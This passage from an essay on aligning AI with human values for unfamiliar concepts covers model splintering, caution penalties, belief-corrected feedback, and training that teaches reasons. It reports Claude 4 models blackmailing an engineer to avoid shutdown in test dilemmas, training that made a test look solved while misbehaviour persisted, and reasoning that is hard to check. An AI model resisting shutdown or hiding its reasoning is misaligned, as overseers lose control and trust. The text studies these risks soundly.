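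The history of medicine suggests that the argument is too strong, though. In 1959 the ventilator, which had saved many patients, made it unclear whether some others were alive. An AI that rejected every plan with such results would have rejected the ventilator. Christiano and colleagues could reply that their rule is for an AI acting before people have had time to think, and that people who have thought about ventilators are free to accept them. That seems reasonable, but it means the rule only postpones the judgment.

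The rule would also miss the hospital quantity if that quantity were a kind of suffering patients couldn't report. No familiar concept would become unclear, so the AI would have no reason to stop.

### Noticing that a goal has come apart

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong starts from the AI's goal instead. He uses the term "model splintering" for cases where an AI moves to a better description of the world and its old goal no longer has one clear meaning. For example, in all of a medical AI's training data, the patients who went home sooner also felt better, so "get patients home sooner" and "make patients feel better" fit the data equally well. If the AI then discovers that raising the hospital quantity gets patients home sooner but leaves them feeling worse, it has to choose between the two goals.

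Let *R* be the old goal, which gives a score to every situation as the AI used to describe it. Let *q* turn a new, more detailed description *e* into the old description of the same situation. A restated goal *R*\* is acceptable if:

*R*\*(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*)) for every *e* that has an old description

Many restatements will pass this test. If all the simple ones also agree about new situations, the extra detail has done no harm. If they disagree, the goal has splintered, and Armstrong wants the AI to become more cautious the more they disagree. De Blanc's agent in the corridor instead carried on with the best available translation of its goal, however bad.

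The AI can also use disagreement to decide when to ask for help, which is useful because human feedback is slow and expensive. Any doctor could explain at once that patients shouldn't feel worse. But Armstrong separates cases like this, where people have a preference the AI hasn't learned, from cases where people's own preferences are undefined. The hospital quantity is one of the undefined cases, where asking isn't enough.

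For such cases, *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* recommends that an AI apply an automatic penalty to any situation in which the usual associations of a strong preference no longer hold. Armstrong's main example is a race of beings who have been willing slaves from birth, like the house elves in *Harry Potter*. The word "slave" normally brings to mind people who want to be free, but these beings do not. If they already exist, there seems little point in freeing them against their will, and it is hard to say whether anyone should change what they want. It is much easier to say that nobody should create them in the first place when robots without consciousness could do the housework.

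The penalty is only a starting point, and other preferences can outweigh it. Armstrong notes that traditional ideas about sexuality have also split into separate parts, and that people may be perfectly happy with that on reflection. He accepts that his rule favours the status quo, but thinks it is better to be prudent than reckless about values.

A commenter on the essay supplied a stronger justification, which Armstrong later accepted. An AI that always picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one that it has overestimated. Suppose a familiar treatment is worth +10 and each of 100 strange ones is worth −20. The AI estimates the familiar treatment correctly, but it overestimates half of the strange ones by 40 and underestimates the rest by 40. Fifty strange treatments therefore appear to be worth +20, so the AI chooses one of them and the patients get −20. The underestimates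 don't cause this harm, because the AI passes over those treatments. If every strange treatment's estimate is reduced by a penalty of 15, the best of them appears to be worth only +5, and the AI chooses the familiar treatment.

### What caution costs

If another strange treatment really is worth +20 and the AI estimates this correctly, the penalty reduces its score to +5 as well, so the patients miss out on a 10-point improvement. The commenter described this kind of loss as an opportunity cost rather than a disaster.

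If a hospital treatment would save five lives among every 1,000 patients, and 10,000 patients a year could use it, delaying it for two years out of caution would lead to 100 deaths that it could have prevented. These deaths would be easy to overlook because the patients would die of their illnesses, not of anything the AI did.

The penalty would also discourage most of the discoveries that people couldn't have made without AI, because human concepts rarely fit AI-discovered ones even at the start. Nobody knows how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, it won't prevent the disaster in the example, and if it is very large, it will have much the same effect as switching off the part of the hospital's AI that finds new quantities.

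A hospital could reduce the downside by making the penalty larger for decisions that are harder to undo. It might let a few volunteers take a drug that raises the quantity for an afternoon, but refuse to put the same drug in the water supply. If the quantity turned out to be a form of suffering, the harm would be limited to a few people for one afternoon.

### Correcting feedback that rests on a mistake

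Caution limits the damage from missing judgments, while other researchers have tried to make better use of the judgments people do give. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but seemed to be holding it, so people rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that the reward was still good evidence about what people wanted. If developers know that a viewer thought the hand was holding the ball, they can conclude that she likes grasping, and train the robot to grasp. In a simplified version of their notation:

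True value = Σ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Feedback = Σ *b*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Each *i* is a feature the person cares about, *w*ᵢ is how much she likes it, *a*ᵢ is how much of it was really there, and *b*ᵢ is how much she believed was there. Developers who know her feedback and beliefs can solve for the *w*ᵢ and then calculate the true value.

For example, suppose a doctor rates treatments on how well they relieve pain and improve sleep. She believes treatment A gave one unit of pain relief and no extra sleep, and rates it 3. She believes treatment B gave one unit of each, and rates it 5. So she values a unit of pain relief at 3 and a unit of sleep at 2. If B really improved only sleep, its true value to her is 2, but a system that used her rating without correcting it would have recorded 5.

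Lang and Forré prove that this works without ambiguity if the person's beliefs cover every combination of features that can really occur, meaning that each real combination can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations she believed she saw. The doctor's beliefs about A and B meet this condition. If she had believed that every treatment gave equal amounts of pain relief and sleep, her ratings would have shown that one unit of each is worth 5 together, but not how to divide the 5 between them. Nobody could then work out what a treatment that improved only sleep was worth to her.

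In practice, developers don't have a complete list of the features a person thinks in terms of, and they can't read her beliefs directly. Lang and Forré therefore show that a rougher model is enough, as long as it can express every set of values and ratings compatible with the correct model. They suggest building the rougher model from a large AI model's internal features, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tried this.

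Their condition also shows why the method can't supply a judgment about the hospital quantity. The doctor has never heard of it, so she doesn't believe that any treatment contains it. Adding and subtracting beliefs that all leave the quantity out can't produce a combination that includes it. Her ratings would therefore look the same whatever value she would put on the quantity.

The method could be more useful once people have had lessons about the quantity. If a hospital knew which pupils had confused the quantity with old age, it could leave their verdicts out of its data on the quantity and use them as evidence of what people think about ageing.

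### Letting the AI extend what it has learned

People often apply their values to new things, and a well-trained AI might do this on their behalf. It would not need feedback on the hospital quantity if it had learned why people object to suffering and could recognise when the same reasons applied. Whether this is achievable depends on how well the values an AI learns in training carry over to situations unlike the training data.

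The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* compares several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

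They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as many of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers then tried examples in which a user had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These worked as well as the earlier examples with 1/28 as much material, and the model also did better on a broader set of safety tests. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

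In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related tests, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training.

Training on near-copies of the test was much less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved.

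These results suggest that reasons carry over better than examples of correct behaviour, as Hills would expect of people. But Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work, and other attempts have failed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early results from training a model, before its final stages of training, on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference.

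Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey, another Anthropic researcher, gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is summarizing experience, not reporting an experiment, but he investigates such failures. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training didn't generalize well.

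Even their best result comes from a much easier case than the hospital's. The situations were new to the model, but blackmail is a familiar concept and nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong, so the researchers could count the model's mistakes. If an AI claimed that the hospital quantity was bad in itself, nobody could check the claim.

People could ask an AI for its reasons, and might recognise a bad argument even if they couldn't judge the concept itself. But the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the AI's verdict. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to check how the model reached an answer.

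Researchers could get closer to the hospital's problem by testing an AI on concepts that were once new to people. They could train a model only on texts from before 1950, explain ventilators to it, and ask what people would decide about patients whose hearts were beating but whose brains had stopped working. If it predicted the main arguments of the next few decades, and who would be on each side, people would have some reason to trust its predictions about the quantity. The test would be easier than the real task in one respect, because the patients were human and the model would have read a great deal about humans.

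### What each substitute still asks of people

None of the four makes human judgment unnecessary.

| Substitute | What people still have to do |
|---|---|
| Leaving it to later selves | Decide whom to trust, and eventually learn the concept |
| Caution | Decide how much benefit to give up, and answer the AI when it asks |
| Correcting feedback | Judge a wide range of cases, in terms they already understand |
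| Letting the AI extend their values | Explain their familiar judgments well, and find some way to check the new ones |

Letting the AI extend people's values takes the least work for each new concept. Anthropic wrote one constitution, and Claude then produced the dilemmas, the advice and the corrections. But letting the AI do this is also the substitute people can check least. Leaving the decision to later selves takes the most work, but it is the only one of the four substitutes meant to end with people understanding the concept and judging it for themselves.

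A hospital could combine these approaches. Its AI could estimate which of the 1,000 quantities people would care about most if they understood them. The hospital could teach those to its patients first and allow only reversible treatments in the meantime. The AI's estimates would determine what people studied, but people would still make the judgments themselves.

The AI might wrongly call a quantity harmless, and then nobody would look at it. To guard against this, the hospital could reserve 10 of its 50 places for quantities drawn at random from those the AI had called harmless. If 5% of the quantities called harmless actually mattered, the chance of drawing at least one of them would be about 40%, and the person who studied it would still have to notice that it mattered.
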